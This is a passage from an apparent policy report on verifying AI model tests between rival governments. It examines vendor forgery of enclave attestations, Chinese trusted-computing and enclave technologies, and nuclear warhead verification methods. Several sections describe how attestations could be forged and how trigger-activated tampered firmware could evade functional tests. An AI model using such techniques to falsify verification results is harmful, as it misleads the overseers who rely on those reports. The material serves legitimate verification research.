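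A long delay before exposure also makes it easier for a government to persuade a vendor to cheat. Detailed press reports about Crypto AG's rigged machines took 28 years to appear. If a company discounts future losses at 8% a year, a loss 20 years away counts for only about a fifth as much as the same loss today, and the managers who agreed to the forgery may have retired by then.

### Cheating only when nobody is likely to notice

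Cryptographers used to design protocols either for participants who follow the rules but try to learn extra information, or for participants who might do anything at all. The first assumption gave weak protection, and the second made protocols very slow. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a case in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses and governments, for which the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

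Their protocols guarantee a minimum probability, called the deterrence factor, that the honest side will detect any attempt to cheat. In one protocol, the first party prepares several encrypted copies of the same calculation. The second party opens all but one of them, chosen at random, to check that they are correct, and the two parties then use the remaining copy. If the first party corrupts one of ten copies, there is a 90% chance that the second party will open it. The deterrence factor is still about 90% after allowing for a second way of cheating, which involves the inputs.

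Nobody can calculate a deterrence factor for a vendor's enclave. China could buy ten servers, take nine apart and use the tenth, but the inspection would reveal nothing if the vendor had kept a copy of the tenth server's key. Cankaya, who applies the covert adversary model to AI verification, points out that an attacker can also practise in secret on a replica and use only the methods that work reliably. This is easy for a vendor, which has as many chips to practise on as it likes.

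Aumann and Lindell also distinguish protocols in which a detected cheater learns nothing from those in which it keeps what it took, which they compare to letting bank robbers keep the money when they are caught. If China discovers that an American model passed an AI test because of a forged report, it can reject the result and demand another test. But if it discovers that a false certificate exposed a Chinese model's weights, the United States still has the weights. Fear of being caught should therefore protect the integrity of results somewhat better than the confidentiality of models.

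Being caught may also do the vendor little harm if China cannot convince anyone else that the vendor cheated. Asharov and Orlandi observe in *Calling out Cheaters* that if the victim has no proof, the cheater loses reputation only with the victim, because outsiders cannot tell a real complaint from an attempt to frame an innocent party. Suppose the vendor gains 10 units if it cheats successfully, gains nothing if it is honest, loses 10 if it is caught by China alone, and loses 90 if it is caught with public proof. By their formula, China would need more than a 50% chance of detection to deter cheating without proof, but only more than 10% with it.

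Their protocols give the victim a certificate that anyone can check, that nobody can use to frame an honest party, and that doesn't reveal the victim's secrets. Some enclave forgeries would leave similar evidence. The clearest example is tampered firmware with the vendor's signature, although the vendor could claim its signing key was stolen. A certificate for a chip that doesn't exist is weaker evidence, because outsiders would have to take China's word that the chip was missing. If the forger used a copied key, the vendor could blame whoever hosted the server for extracting it.

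Switzerland had evidence that Crypto AG was rigging its machines long before it had proof. According to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, the engineer Peter Frutiger complained to the justice ministry after the company fired him in 1977, and the head of the federal police quietly had some machines examined. The examiners found that the algorithms were not what they should have been, but they did not find enough to go to court, and Crypto went on selling rigged machines for decades.

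### What exposure cost earlier vendors

Crypto AG's experience in the 1990s is the closest thing to a direct test of the reputation argument. Hans Bühler, one of its best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, and Iran held him for nine months. He had known nothing about the rigged machines, but he came home suspicious and began accusing the company in public. Miller names Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia among the countries that cancelled or suspended their contracts. By the mid-1990s, according to the CIA's history, Crypto would have gone out of business without US government money.

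Some customers left, but many other governments never got around to replacing their machines. It is hard to say how much of Crypto's decline was due to the Bühler affair, because the company had already lost money for several years in the 1980s and online encryption was becoming more common.

Crypto also worked to limit the damage. Crypto Museum recounts that its chief executive denied everything on television, and that the company paid Bühler 250,000 Swiss francs and later took him to court. Under a settlement in 1995, Bühler had to declare his accusations groundless and would owe 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press. An official in Swiss military intelligence had told the CIA he could ensure that any official investigation found no manipulation. A vendor backed by intelligence services can therefore make proof of cheating less likely even after someone has accused it.

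By the time the full story came out in 2020, the CIA had already sold the company's assets, and others bore the penalty. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3515/2020, B-4393/2020* (2020) records that the Swiss government suspended export licence applications from Crypto International, which had bought the brand and the foreign business. Crypto International's chairman told Miller that he had never heard of the CIA's role.

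The financial data are better for the American cases, but the link between the data and the scandals is weaker. The table's revenue and order figures come from the companies' financial reports, and its last column gives the companies' explanations or denials.

| Vendor and disclosure | Recorded effect | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, from 1993 | At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts | Its machines had never been rigged |
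| RSA, December 2013 | Revenue was close to $1 billion in both 2013 and 2014 | It had not knowingly adopted a flawed generator |
| Juniper, December 2015 | Total revenue rose about 3% in 2016, but sales of security products fell by about a quarter | It had received no reports of attacks using the flaws |
| Cisco, from June 2013 | Orders from China fell 18% in the quarter to October 2013. Total revenue fell 3% in the year to July 2014 and rose 4% the next year | The disclosures hurt orders in China, but the wider slump had mostly other causes |

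RSA's total revenue is a poor measure of what Dual EC cost it, because the software that contained Dual EC made up a small part of the business. Several speakers withdrew from RSA's annual conference in protest, but RSA reported record attendance. Reuters reported that the $10 million payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year, so the people who negotiated the contract may have seen it as a large gain even though it was trivial for the company as a whole.

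Juniper's security sales had been falling before the announcement, and customers were already moving away from the old NetScreen firewalls. The company itself had found and reported the altered code, so many customers may have seen it as a victim.

Cisco's lost orders are the most quoted evidence that surveillance scandals cost American companies money. But orders from India and Mexico fell by the same 18% as those from China, and orders from Brazil and Russia fell further. Cisco's shares fell 11% in a day after it announced these figures and forecast a sharp drop in revenue for the next quarter. The drop in orders came months before newspapers published the photograph of NSA staff opening a Cisco box.

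Chinese government purchasing offers firmer evidence of a lasting effect. Reuters reported in February 2015 that a central procurement list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Chinese products had taken many of the places on the list, so protecting local industry is as plausible an explanation as fear of the NSA.

None of the three American companies went bankrupt as DigiNotar did, partly because customers cannot replace their equipment as quickly as browser makers dropped DigiNotar's certificates. But none of them was caught deliberately forging an attestation. Customers might react more harshly to that, since an attestation's only purpose is to prove trustworthiness.

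### What buyers could withhold from Nvidia

Beijing has little Nvidia revenue left to threaten. Mathur reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. According to Fortune, it had sold almost none there a year earlier. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not explain why. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia still expected revenue to rise to about $130 billion in the next quarter, in a forecast that included no data-centre computing sales to China. Nvidia may still sell other products there, but its products outside data centres brought in only $8.2 billion worldwide.

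The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. China cannot deter Nvidia from cheating by threatening a boycott it has already begun, unless it offers to end the boycott in return for good behaviour.

That offer could be valuable. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. That is roughly 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Huang wanted permission to sell in China at the time, so his estimate may well be too high. Washington would also have to allow the sales. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to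 China for at least 18 months.

Beijing has more influence over Intel, which earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China in 2024. China might therefore prefer a test server with an Intel main processor, but Intel's fear of losing Chinese customers would not stop Nvidia from forging the GPU's report.

Buyers in third countries could do Nvidia much more harm than China could. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides the latest quarter's data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The biggest hyperscalers are American and probably wouldn't abandon Nvidia for deceiving China. The second group includes many foreign customers, though the figures don't show how many. If that group moved a fifth of its spending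 elsewhere, Nvidia would lose $9.5 billion a quarter, about four times its recent sales to China.

These buyers would have trouble finding a replacement that solved the problem. AMD is also American, and a government that worried about state interference might not feel safer with Huawei. Nvidia might not lose revenue at first if they left. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated Washington's November restrictions on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Kress said the backlog of orders was so long that total revenue would not suffer. If she was right, other customers would also buy the chips that an angry government refused.

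The Jefferies estimate also shows how much Washington could make a vendor lose for refusing it. One export rule put at risk about five or six times what China would spend in a year at its recent rate. The home state can therefore raise R in the model until it is comparable to the loss from exposure, at least while demand for chips is strong enough to protect the vendor from a boycott.

### Where reputation gives little protection

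A secret order makes the cheating less likely to be exposed and gives the vendor an excuse if it is. Customers may forgive a company that had no choice, particularly when its American competitors are subject to the same laws.

The home state can also compensate the vendor, as the CIA did when it kept Crypto in business. It could do so less openly through contracts, tax relief or export licences, which a rival would struggle to distinguish from ordinary industrial policy. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. As a shareholder, it would share in any losses from a scandal, which gives it a reason for caution, but it might accept a tenth of Intel's losses in exchange for a rival's best model.

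Even proof of a forgery might not alarm other customers if the forgery had a single target. A Brazilian bank could reasonably decide that an American intelligence operation against a Chinese laboratory did not threaten its own data. Crypto's owners relied on a similar division when they sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. A forged report in one treaty test would therefore put much less of Nvidia's business at risk than a backdoor in every GPU.

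An employee secretly working for an intelligence service may not care about the company's reputation. Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician who reassured Argentina on Crypto's behalf, later told American officials that he had seen himself as "engaged in a critical struggle for the benefit of Western intelligence", according to Miller. Such a person cares far more about loyalty, money and the risk of prison than about the company's lost sales. A vendor worried about its reputation has good reason to guard against infiltration, for instance by requiring several people to approve each signature. But if it discovered that someone had copied a key, the same worry might tempt it to keep quiet, and China would go on accepting reports signed with that key.

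## China's own trusted computing and enclave technology

A government can build its own root of trust if neither law nor commercial self-interest makes a foreign vendor safe enough, and China began doing so in the 2000s. It now has national encryption algorithms, its own security chips, and enclaves from the chip makers Hygon and Huawei that sign their reports with Chinese keys. Huawei says its Ascend AI chips also have enclaves, though the scale is unclear. Chinese users can therefore do some work without American keys, but the US government has much the same reasons to distrust Huawei's signature as the Chinese government has to distrust Nvidia's.

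### A Chinese replacement for the TPM

Most PCs and servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software the machine has loaded. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM, which can later sign a summary of the hashes. Five American companies, including Intel and AMD, founded the group that writes the TPM standard.

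China designed the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) to do the same job with Chinese algorithms. The IETF's *SM Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021) lists them as SM2 for authentication, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. All three have close American counterparts. SM2, for example, signs with elliptic-curve keys, as AMD's chips do. The IETF labels the Chinese algorithms as not recommended for protecting web connections, but it applies that label to methods it has not fully reviewed, so the label is not evidence of a flaw.

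Chinese regulation protected domestic security chips from foreign competition. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference presentation, explains that products whose main function was encryption, including TPM chips, needed state certification, and that China allowed no foreign encryption products. A law in force since 2020 has loosened these rules.

China also had a security reason to develop its own standards, because Dual EC had shown that a country that adopts another's standard may adopt a hidden weakness with it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue in *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* that local institutions must develop China's key security systems. An American analyst could raise the same worry about SM2 and ask how China chose the constants for its elliptic curve.

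In a test between the two governments, though, who owns the keys would matter more than which algorithm they use. American engineers can check an SM2 signature with ordinary open-source software, but they cannot check whether the signing key was ever inside a real chip.

They should also ask who else holds the keys used for encryption. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) mentions that the TCM has a "double-certificate structure". In Chinese practice this usually means that there is one key pair for signing and another for encryption, and that a key management centre generates the encryption pair and keeps a copy. A company can use the copy to recover lost data, but an American developer shouldn't encrypt its model's weights with such a key.

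### Trusted Computing 3.0

The TPM relies on other software to send it hashes. The BIOS runs first, so an attacker who altered it could make it send the hash of the original version. A Chinese patent summarised in Patsnap's *Credible platform module and active measurement method thereof* addresses this by having the security chip take the first measurement itself.

Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made this idea part of a design he calls Trusted Computing 3.0. In his account, version 1.0 was the use of backup components to survive faults, and version 2.0 was the TPM. Version 3.0 adds a Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), a separate computer that checks the main one. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, from an open-source operating system that Huawei started, describes one version. Together with Shen's paper, it gives this sequence:

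1. When the server receives power, the control module starts before the main processor and checks the BIOS.
2. As the operating system loads, the server measures each start-up file, including the kernel (the core of the operating system).
3. While the server is running, an agent in the operating system sends the control module code and data from the programs it protects.
4. The control module compares these with rules and reference values from a management centre, and uses the TCM for any cryptography.

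Shen and colleagues reported that by 2016 an industry alliance for the design had more than 180 members, and the national power grid was using the design to protect its dispatching system. The openEuler version relies on other companies for the agent and the management centre, and its guide lists only one supported server, Huawei's TaiShan 200 model 2280.

Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Secure Processor now also correct the TPM's original weakness. The Chinese design goes further by checking programs while they run, but it probably appeals to Beijing mainly because no American company controls the first check.

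The control module might alarm a foreign visitor because it has its own processor, memory and operating system, starts before the host and monitors it. It is much like the Intel Management Engine, which a Chinese industry group denounced in 2024. Huawei builds its version into the server's networked baseboard management controller.

The control module can report what software a server has loaded, but it doesn't create an enclave that would hide a model's weights from the server's operator.

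### Hygon's enclaves and their AMD ancestry

Hygon makes server processors descended from AMD's. In 2016 AMD licensed its first Zen design to joint ventures with Hygon's parent company. In June 2019 the United States added Hygon to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and AMD did not license its later designs to the company.

Hygon's enclave technology, called CSV, turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, as AMD's SEV does. *基于runtime-attestation使用机密容器*, a Chinese set-up guide for a 32-core Hygon processor, includes a step for adding "kvm_amd.sev=1", the same setting that turns on AMD's SEV in Linux.

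The keys have a similar history. Hygon's source code on docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers, names a Hygon Root Key, a Hygon Signing Key, a Chip Endorsement Key and several keys for each machine. AMD's first version of SEV used the same arrangement, with AMD's root and signing keys at the top. If Hygon kept AMD's order, its root key certifies the signing key, which certifies each chip. Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, a code library for CSV, includes the root certificate and lists a Hygon web server as its source.

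Hygon therefore certifies its own chips, and AMD's root key can't be used to forge their reports. But Hygon kept some of AMD's circuits when it replaced the keys. If the licensed design had contained a hidden function, Hygon would have had to find it to remove it.

Hygon may also have inherited mistakes from AMD. AMD's original Chip Endorsement Key did not change with the firmware, so AMD adopted versioned keys after the attack in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. Hygon's code still refers to a Chip Endorsement Key, so a verifier should check whether that key changes with the firmware. The microcode flaw that Google found also goes back to the first Zen design. Hygon may have corrected both problems, but a verifier has good reason to test for them because Hygon's chips descend from AMD's.

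### Enclaves on Huawei and Phytium processors

Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use the Arm architecture. Arm's older enclave technology, TrustZone, divides a processor into a normal world and a secure one. Huawei says that traditional TrustZone systems run only applications approved by the device's manufacturer, which makes them awkward for general computing. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines instead.

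Kunpeng servers at first lacked the hardware for CCA, so Huawei imitated its main features with a system called virtCCA. According to a Huawei white paper on computing security (Huawei, 2025), a small monitor in TrustZone's secure world creates each protected virtual machine, assigns its memory, and stops the host's software from reading it. Documentation for the newer Kunpeng 950 describes a CCA version with remote attestation and faster processing of the SM algorithms.

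Huawei's *Hardware RoT* states that the fuses of Kunpeng processors and of Huawei's baseboard controllers hold a root key and a root public key. Huawei presumably certifies the keys that come from them. It also runs a separate enclave service in its cloud. Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation* states that the service's attestation includes a certificate chain from Huawei's own system, QingTian.

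Huawei's Kunpeng processors can reserve a GPU or other device for one enclave, even if the device has no enclave technology. The processor blocks other software from the connection, and the device doesn't have to prove its identity or encrypt its traffic. This should stop a dishonest cloud administrator who has only software access. But a treaty partner should be cautious about relying on it, because the verifier would get no signature from the GPU, and a host who could open the server might replace the GPU or tap its connection.

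Phytium, based in Tianjin, also designs Arm-compatible processors, with built-in cryptographic circuits and support for an enclave. Chinese researchers have proposed running the TPCM inside such an enclave instead of on a separate chip. There is little public evidence about Phytium's attestation keys. If Phytium fuses the keys into its chips and certifies them, it has the same power over those chips' attestation reports as Huawei has over Kunpeng's.

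### What Huawei's Ascend chips offer

Huawei's alternative to Nvidia GPUs is its line of Ascend chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). According to its September 2025 white paper, an "NPU TEE" (trusted execution environment) keeps the model's weights, the user's input and intermediate results in memory that the host cannot read. The chip clears this memory before another user's task begins. It also produces a signed report of its identity and security status, so Huawei claims both confidential computing and remote attestation for Ascend.

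The white paper's one example of real use is Celia, the assistant on Huawei's phones, which sends requests that a phone can't handle to models running inside Ascend enclaves. A popular assistant could involve many chips, but the white paper doesn't give their number or model. Huawei described enclaves covering whole clusters of Ascend chips as a future development, and such clusters would matter for testing the largest models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the new accelerator uses the Ascend 950PR, so a state would need to know whether Huawei's claims cover that chip.

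The most detailed technical account is *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. They built a research prototype by modifying the firmware of an Ascend 910A to protect a model and data whose owners distrust both each other and the machine's operator. Two governments in a treaty test would be in a very similar position. The researchers presented an earlier version in *ASCEND-CC* (2024).

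In their design, the model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a separate secret key with the chip and send it encrypted files through the host. The chip cuts off the host's access to the memory holding the files. It then checks that the host has not added or changed any operations, because a single extra command could copy the weights into the answer. The chip decrypts the files and runs the model only after these steps. It encrypts the answer before restoring the host's access to that memory. In the two examples the researchers highlight, the protection slowed the model's answers by less than 1%.

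This design doesn't need an enclave on the main processor, whereas an Nvidia GPU needs one from Intel or AMD. The verifier so has fewer components to trust, but Huawei alone vouches for the result. If the parties added a Kunpeng enclave, Huawei would be certifying that too.

The prototype leaves several problems for a treaty test. A single 910A doesn't have enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. The host can see the model's structure, though not its weights, and the researchers exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from such things as timing. They also assume that the cloud provider supplies the certificate system the two owners use to recognise the chip, although they otherwise treat that provider as hostile. In a treaty test, somebody else would have to certify the chip, most obviously Huawei.

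Evidence about other Chinese accelerators is weaker. Hygon labels its code library as being for "CSV and DCU", and DCU is its line of AI accelerators. This suggests that Hygon has worked on attestation for them, but does not show that customers can use it.

Some Chinese customers still rely on American roots of trust. Alibaba Cloud's *構建異構機密計算環境*, updated in February 2026, describes a rented server that combines an Intel TDX enclave with a GPU in confidential-computing mode. The GPU uses NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips. The customer must therefore trust Intel and Nvidia, even though a Chinese company runs the server.

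### Penglai and HyperEnclave

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed Penglai, an enclave system designed to make enclaves less dependent on one vendor's closed technology. It is built for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use to design processors. A small, highly privileged program called a monitor creates the enclaves and keeps other software out of their memory. Outsiders can read Penglai's source code, but a manufacturer still has to put a key into each chip and certify it. Dhar and colleagues list an academic design for an AI accelerator that builds on Penglai.

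HyperEnclave uses the virtualization features of ordinary processors instead of special enclave hardware, as *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains. A small software layer isolates the enclaves, and a TPM supports attestation. *HyperEnclave* (2022) reports that the system's developers built it on AMD servers, used it internally for real work, and could run programs written for Intel's SGX with few or no changes.

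Companies outside China want this independence too. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, asks whether customers can use enclaves without depending fully on the processor vendor's root. HyperEnclave removes only part of that dependence. The company that certifies the TPM replaces AMD as the source of the signature, but AMD's processor and microcode still run the software layer, so tampered microcode could still falsify the result.

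| System | Who certifies the keys | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon CSV | Hygon | Commercial product |
| Kunpeng virtCCA and CCA | Presumably Huawei | Commercial product |
| Huawei Cloud's QingTian enclaves | Huawei Cloud | Commercial service |
| Phytium | Unclear, perhaps Phytium | Commercial processors |
| Ascend NPU TEE | Presumably Huawei | In use for Celia, according to Huawei |
| Penglai | Whoever manufactures the chip | Research system |
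| HyperEnclave | The TPM's manufacturer | Research system, used internally |

### Testing and documentation

Much of what outsiders know about Intel's and AMD's enclaves comes from people who attacked them. A state should expect Chinese chips to undergo the same hostile testing, which official certificates can only partly replace.

Huawei says its boot firmware, BIOS, security-module firmware and baseboard controller software have passed Common Criteria evaluations, in which a licensed laboratory checks a product against stated security requirements. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* confirms one of these, a certificate from the Dutch scheme for version 3.03.00.21 of the baseboard software, valid from November 2022 to November 2027. Beijing does not control the laboratory that did this evaluation. But the certificate covers only one version of one component, and Huawei's list of certified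 parts doesn't include the Ascend enclave.

In *Unearthing the TrustedCore* (2020), independent researchers Busch, Westphal and Müller reverse-engineered an older Huawei enclave, the TrustZone software on phones released in 2016 and 2018, and reported severe flaws in its design and code. Kunpeng and Ascend are different products and may not have the same flaws, but a Chinese enclave can clearly fail in the same ordinary ways as an American one.

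Counting published flaws would be a poor way to compare Chinese and American chips. Researchers can rent an AMD or Intel enclave almost anywhere, and a long list of flaws partly reflects how many people have looked for them. China's rules on reporting flaws to the government may also delay publication.

Chinese vendors publish useful instructions. Huawei provides English guides to its Kunpeng enclaves, and its *What's New* lists a guide to using GPUs with them, added in March 2026. *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* also lists fixed vulnerabilities, but it describes the list as covering open-source and third-party software, which would leave out Huawei's own code. Hygon's library lets programmers inspect how software handles its certificates.

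A verifier would need more than instructions for using an enclave, because these do not reveal what its firmware does. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that national cybersecurity agencies, among others, recommend open-source enclave firmware as a condition for independent checks. Nvidia's closed GPU firmware fails that standard, and Chinese vendors should have to meet it too.

### Why Washington would distrust a Chinese root

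To rely on an attestation from an Ascend chip, an American agency would have to trust Huawei in all the ways that China has to trust Nvidia, and China's intelligence law gives Huawei little protection against a secret demand for help.

The US government already treats Huawei as a security risk and has barred federal agencies from buying its telecommunications equipment since August 2019. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without permission could violate American export rules. An American laboratory might therefore need its own government's approval to run a model on an Ascend server, even for a treaty test. Like Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia, these measures combine security fears with competition over who will supply the world's AI chips, and they don't show that Huawei's enclaves are insecure.

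If the tests ran on Huawei hardware, the two sides would swap the risks they face with Nvidia. Washington would fear that a passing result had been forged when it tested a Chinese model, and an American developer would fear losing its weights when China tested its model.

The governments might instead each test their own models on their own country's chips, Nvidia for the United States and Ascend for China, and exchange the signed reports. This would keep each country's weights off the other's hardware. But each report would come from a machine whose vendor answers to the government under inspection, so each government could fully trust its own report but would have no good reason to believe the one it received.

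## How nuclear arms control dealt with untrusted equipment

Nuclear arms control faced the problem of trusting a rival's equipment long before AI did. If two governments agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, each would want to confirm that the other was dismantling real ones. This would require electronic instruments that both governments trusted, whoever supplied them. Laboratories have worked on such instruments since the late 1980s, but none has satisfied both the government that owns the warheads and the government that inspects them. Inspectors under actual treaties used much simpler equipment, which was possible because it measured much less.

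### What each side fears from the instrument

In arms control, the host (the equivalent of the prover in an AI test) owns the warhead, and the inspector (the verifier) checks it. Warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector can use this radiation to recognise a warhead, but *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) warns that an inspector could also use it to reverse-engineer the weapon. The host therefore won't show the inspector the raw measurement, so a machine has to interpret it.

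The host fears that the machine will leak the warhead's design, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or data left in its memory. The inspector fears a "hidden switch", a secret feature that makes the machine accept a fake warhead.

In 2001, an American government task force defined one process to address the inspector's concern and another for the host's. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) records the definitions. Equipment authentication is how the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that the reported information reflects the true state of the item. Equipment certification is how the host assures itself that the system will not reveal classified information. These processes correspond roughly to integrity and confidentiality in an AI test.

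The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has typically used "authentication" to mean checking that data is valid and "vulnerability assessment" to mean checking the equipment. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, point out that this difference in terminology can cause confusion. The signature on an enclave's report mostly provides authentication in the IAEA's sense. Checking that the chip holding the signing key works as its vendor claims is equipment authentication in the American sense.

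### Information barriers

The usual remedy is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets the detector collect secret data but releases only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. Some barriers check attributes, for instance whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides already accept as real.

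The barrier has to block signals in both directions, because the host could use a signal from outside to operate a hidden switch. In the design Kouzes and Fuller describe, a watchdog circuit erases the data if someone opens the machine during a secret measurement. The machine also has an open mode that lets the inspector see detailed results from unclassified radioactive sources.

An enclave that returns only a pass or fail for a secret model does much the same job as an information barrier and has the same weakness. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) observes that an information barrier shifts the problem of verification from the warhead to the barrier.

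### Who supplies the instrument, and who touches it last

Inspectors supply the equipment for most IAEA inspections. In warhead inspections, the host usually insists on supplying it, because a leaked warhead design cannot be taken back. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines the supplier as the last party to have sole control of the equipment, so a detector made by a commercial company counts as the host's if the host had sole control of it before the inspection.

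Each side would therefore like to be the last to examine the machine in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way round this conflict at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory:

1. The two sides design the instrument together and produce several identical copies.
2. The host examines and certifies the copies.
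3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home. Any left over go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copies it took home and compares them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy in the host's facility.
6. They use that copy to measure the warhead.

The host certifies every copy before the inspector chooses among them, and cannot know in advance which ones the inspector will dismantle. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three home to dismantle. If the host tampers with two, the chance that the inspector uses a tampered copy and takes home only good ones is about 13%. Tampering with more or fewer copies would not improve the host's odds, and with two there is a 53% chance that the inspector takes home at least one tampered copy.

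These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any tampering it encounters. They also assume that nobody swaps the chosen copy before the measurement, so the inspector has to guard it with seals and cameras. MacArthur and colleagues warned that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to do it in practice was not well understood. Their proposal also depends on joint design, which earlier projects had only partly tried.

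The inspector would most like to take home the copy of the machine that measured the warhead, because its result is the one that counts. But that copy has handled secret data, some of which might remain in a memory chip. Designers try to avoid this by using only memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The host would still have to be sure that the machine had no other memory, and a hostile inspector who had helped design it might have hidden some. If the host let the machine go and was wrong, the inspector could extract the secrets. According to Kütt and Glaser, no system has yet both satisfied the host and given the inspector high confidence, which could require access to the machine after the measurement.

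The governments in an AI test would have the same dispute over a server that had just held a secret model.

### What functional tests can miss

Inspectors can also test the instrument with radioactive sources whose properties they know. These tests should reveal a broken or badly designed machine, but Kouzes and Fuller point out that they cannot reveal a hidden feature that only a particular trigger activates. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange. MacArthur and colleagues note that the test object would have to contain kilograms of nuclear material, and that the host would probably know which object was in the machine.

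Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a more demanding test in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. The inspector runs the instrument under randomly chosen settings before the host has access to it, repeats the same sequence afterwards, and checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

In one experiment, the researchers played a host who had secretly removed 10% of a warhead's nuclear material. They altered the instrument's software to duplicate about 10% of the gamma rays it recorded, but only between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection. The measurements used random settings, including the clock time. Of 100 measurements, 38 raised the alarm, while an untampered instrument raised none. In a second experiment, the altered software adjusted any unusual total towards an expected value, and 70 of 100 measurements raised the alarm.

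The researchers acknowledge that a better attack might activate only when the instrument detected weapons material, and that inspectors who tested with caesium, as the researchers did, would miss it. Firmware that falsified results only when it detected the agreed AI testing program could escape discovery in the same way. The method also works less well with an information barrier, which releases only a few bits to compare.

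### The Trusted Radiation Identification System

Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, combined several of these protections in a portable instrument called the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). The instrument compares an object's gamma rays with a template, and its design assumes that the host supplies the instrument. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two identical computers inside a welded steel case. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one communicates with the operator's keypad and display. They exchange light signals through pinholes in a steel plate. Once the secret measurement begins, they can send each other only whole numbers, each representing a fixed command or message.

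The comparison needs remarkably little data. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that TRIS uses only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy. A table by Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, shows that two of the 16 bands are left out of the comparison, one because it is too sensitive to calibration errors and the other because it varies between samples of plutonium. (The 2001 paper gives 17 bands. One of Seager's 16 joins two separate ranges, which may explain the difference.)

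TRIS then calculates a statistic called reduced chi-squared, which is about 1 if the object differs from the template only by chance. It accepts the object if the result is below 4.

To check the firmware, the inspector types in a number. Each computer hashes the number together with its firmware and displays the result, which must match the result from an identical machine whose firmware the inspector knows to be correct. This resembles an attestation without a vendor's signature. TRIS does use a signing key to protect the template from alteration, but it computes that key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side can work out the key from its own number alone.

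The inspector can also scan the case for tampering, which takes about ten minutes. The scanner uses electrical currents to map the random crystal patterns in the welds, which identify the case. Seager shows scans of a test canister before and after engineers drilled small holes and plugged or welded them. The scans can reveal repairs invisible to the eye.

TRIS still had gaps. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that the component that sorted the detector's signals was outside the protected case, and that the firmware check did not cover data on one programmable chip inside the case. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe a third in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

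An older Sandia instrument that uses the same principle has confirmed the identity of plutonium components at Pantex, an American warhead plant, since 1994. But the United States is both host and inspector there, so it does not have to convince another state of the results.

### Programmable chips

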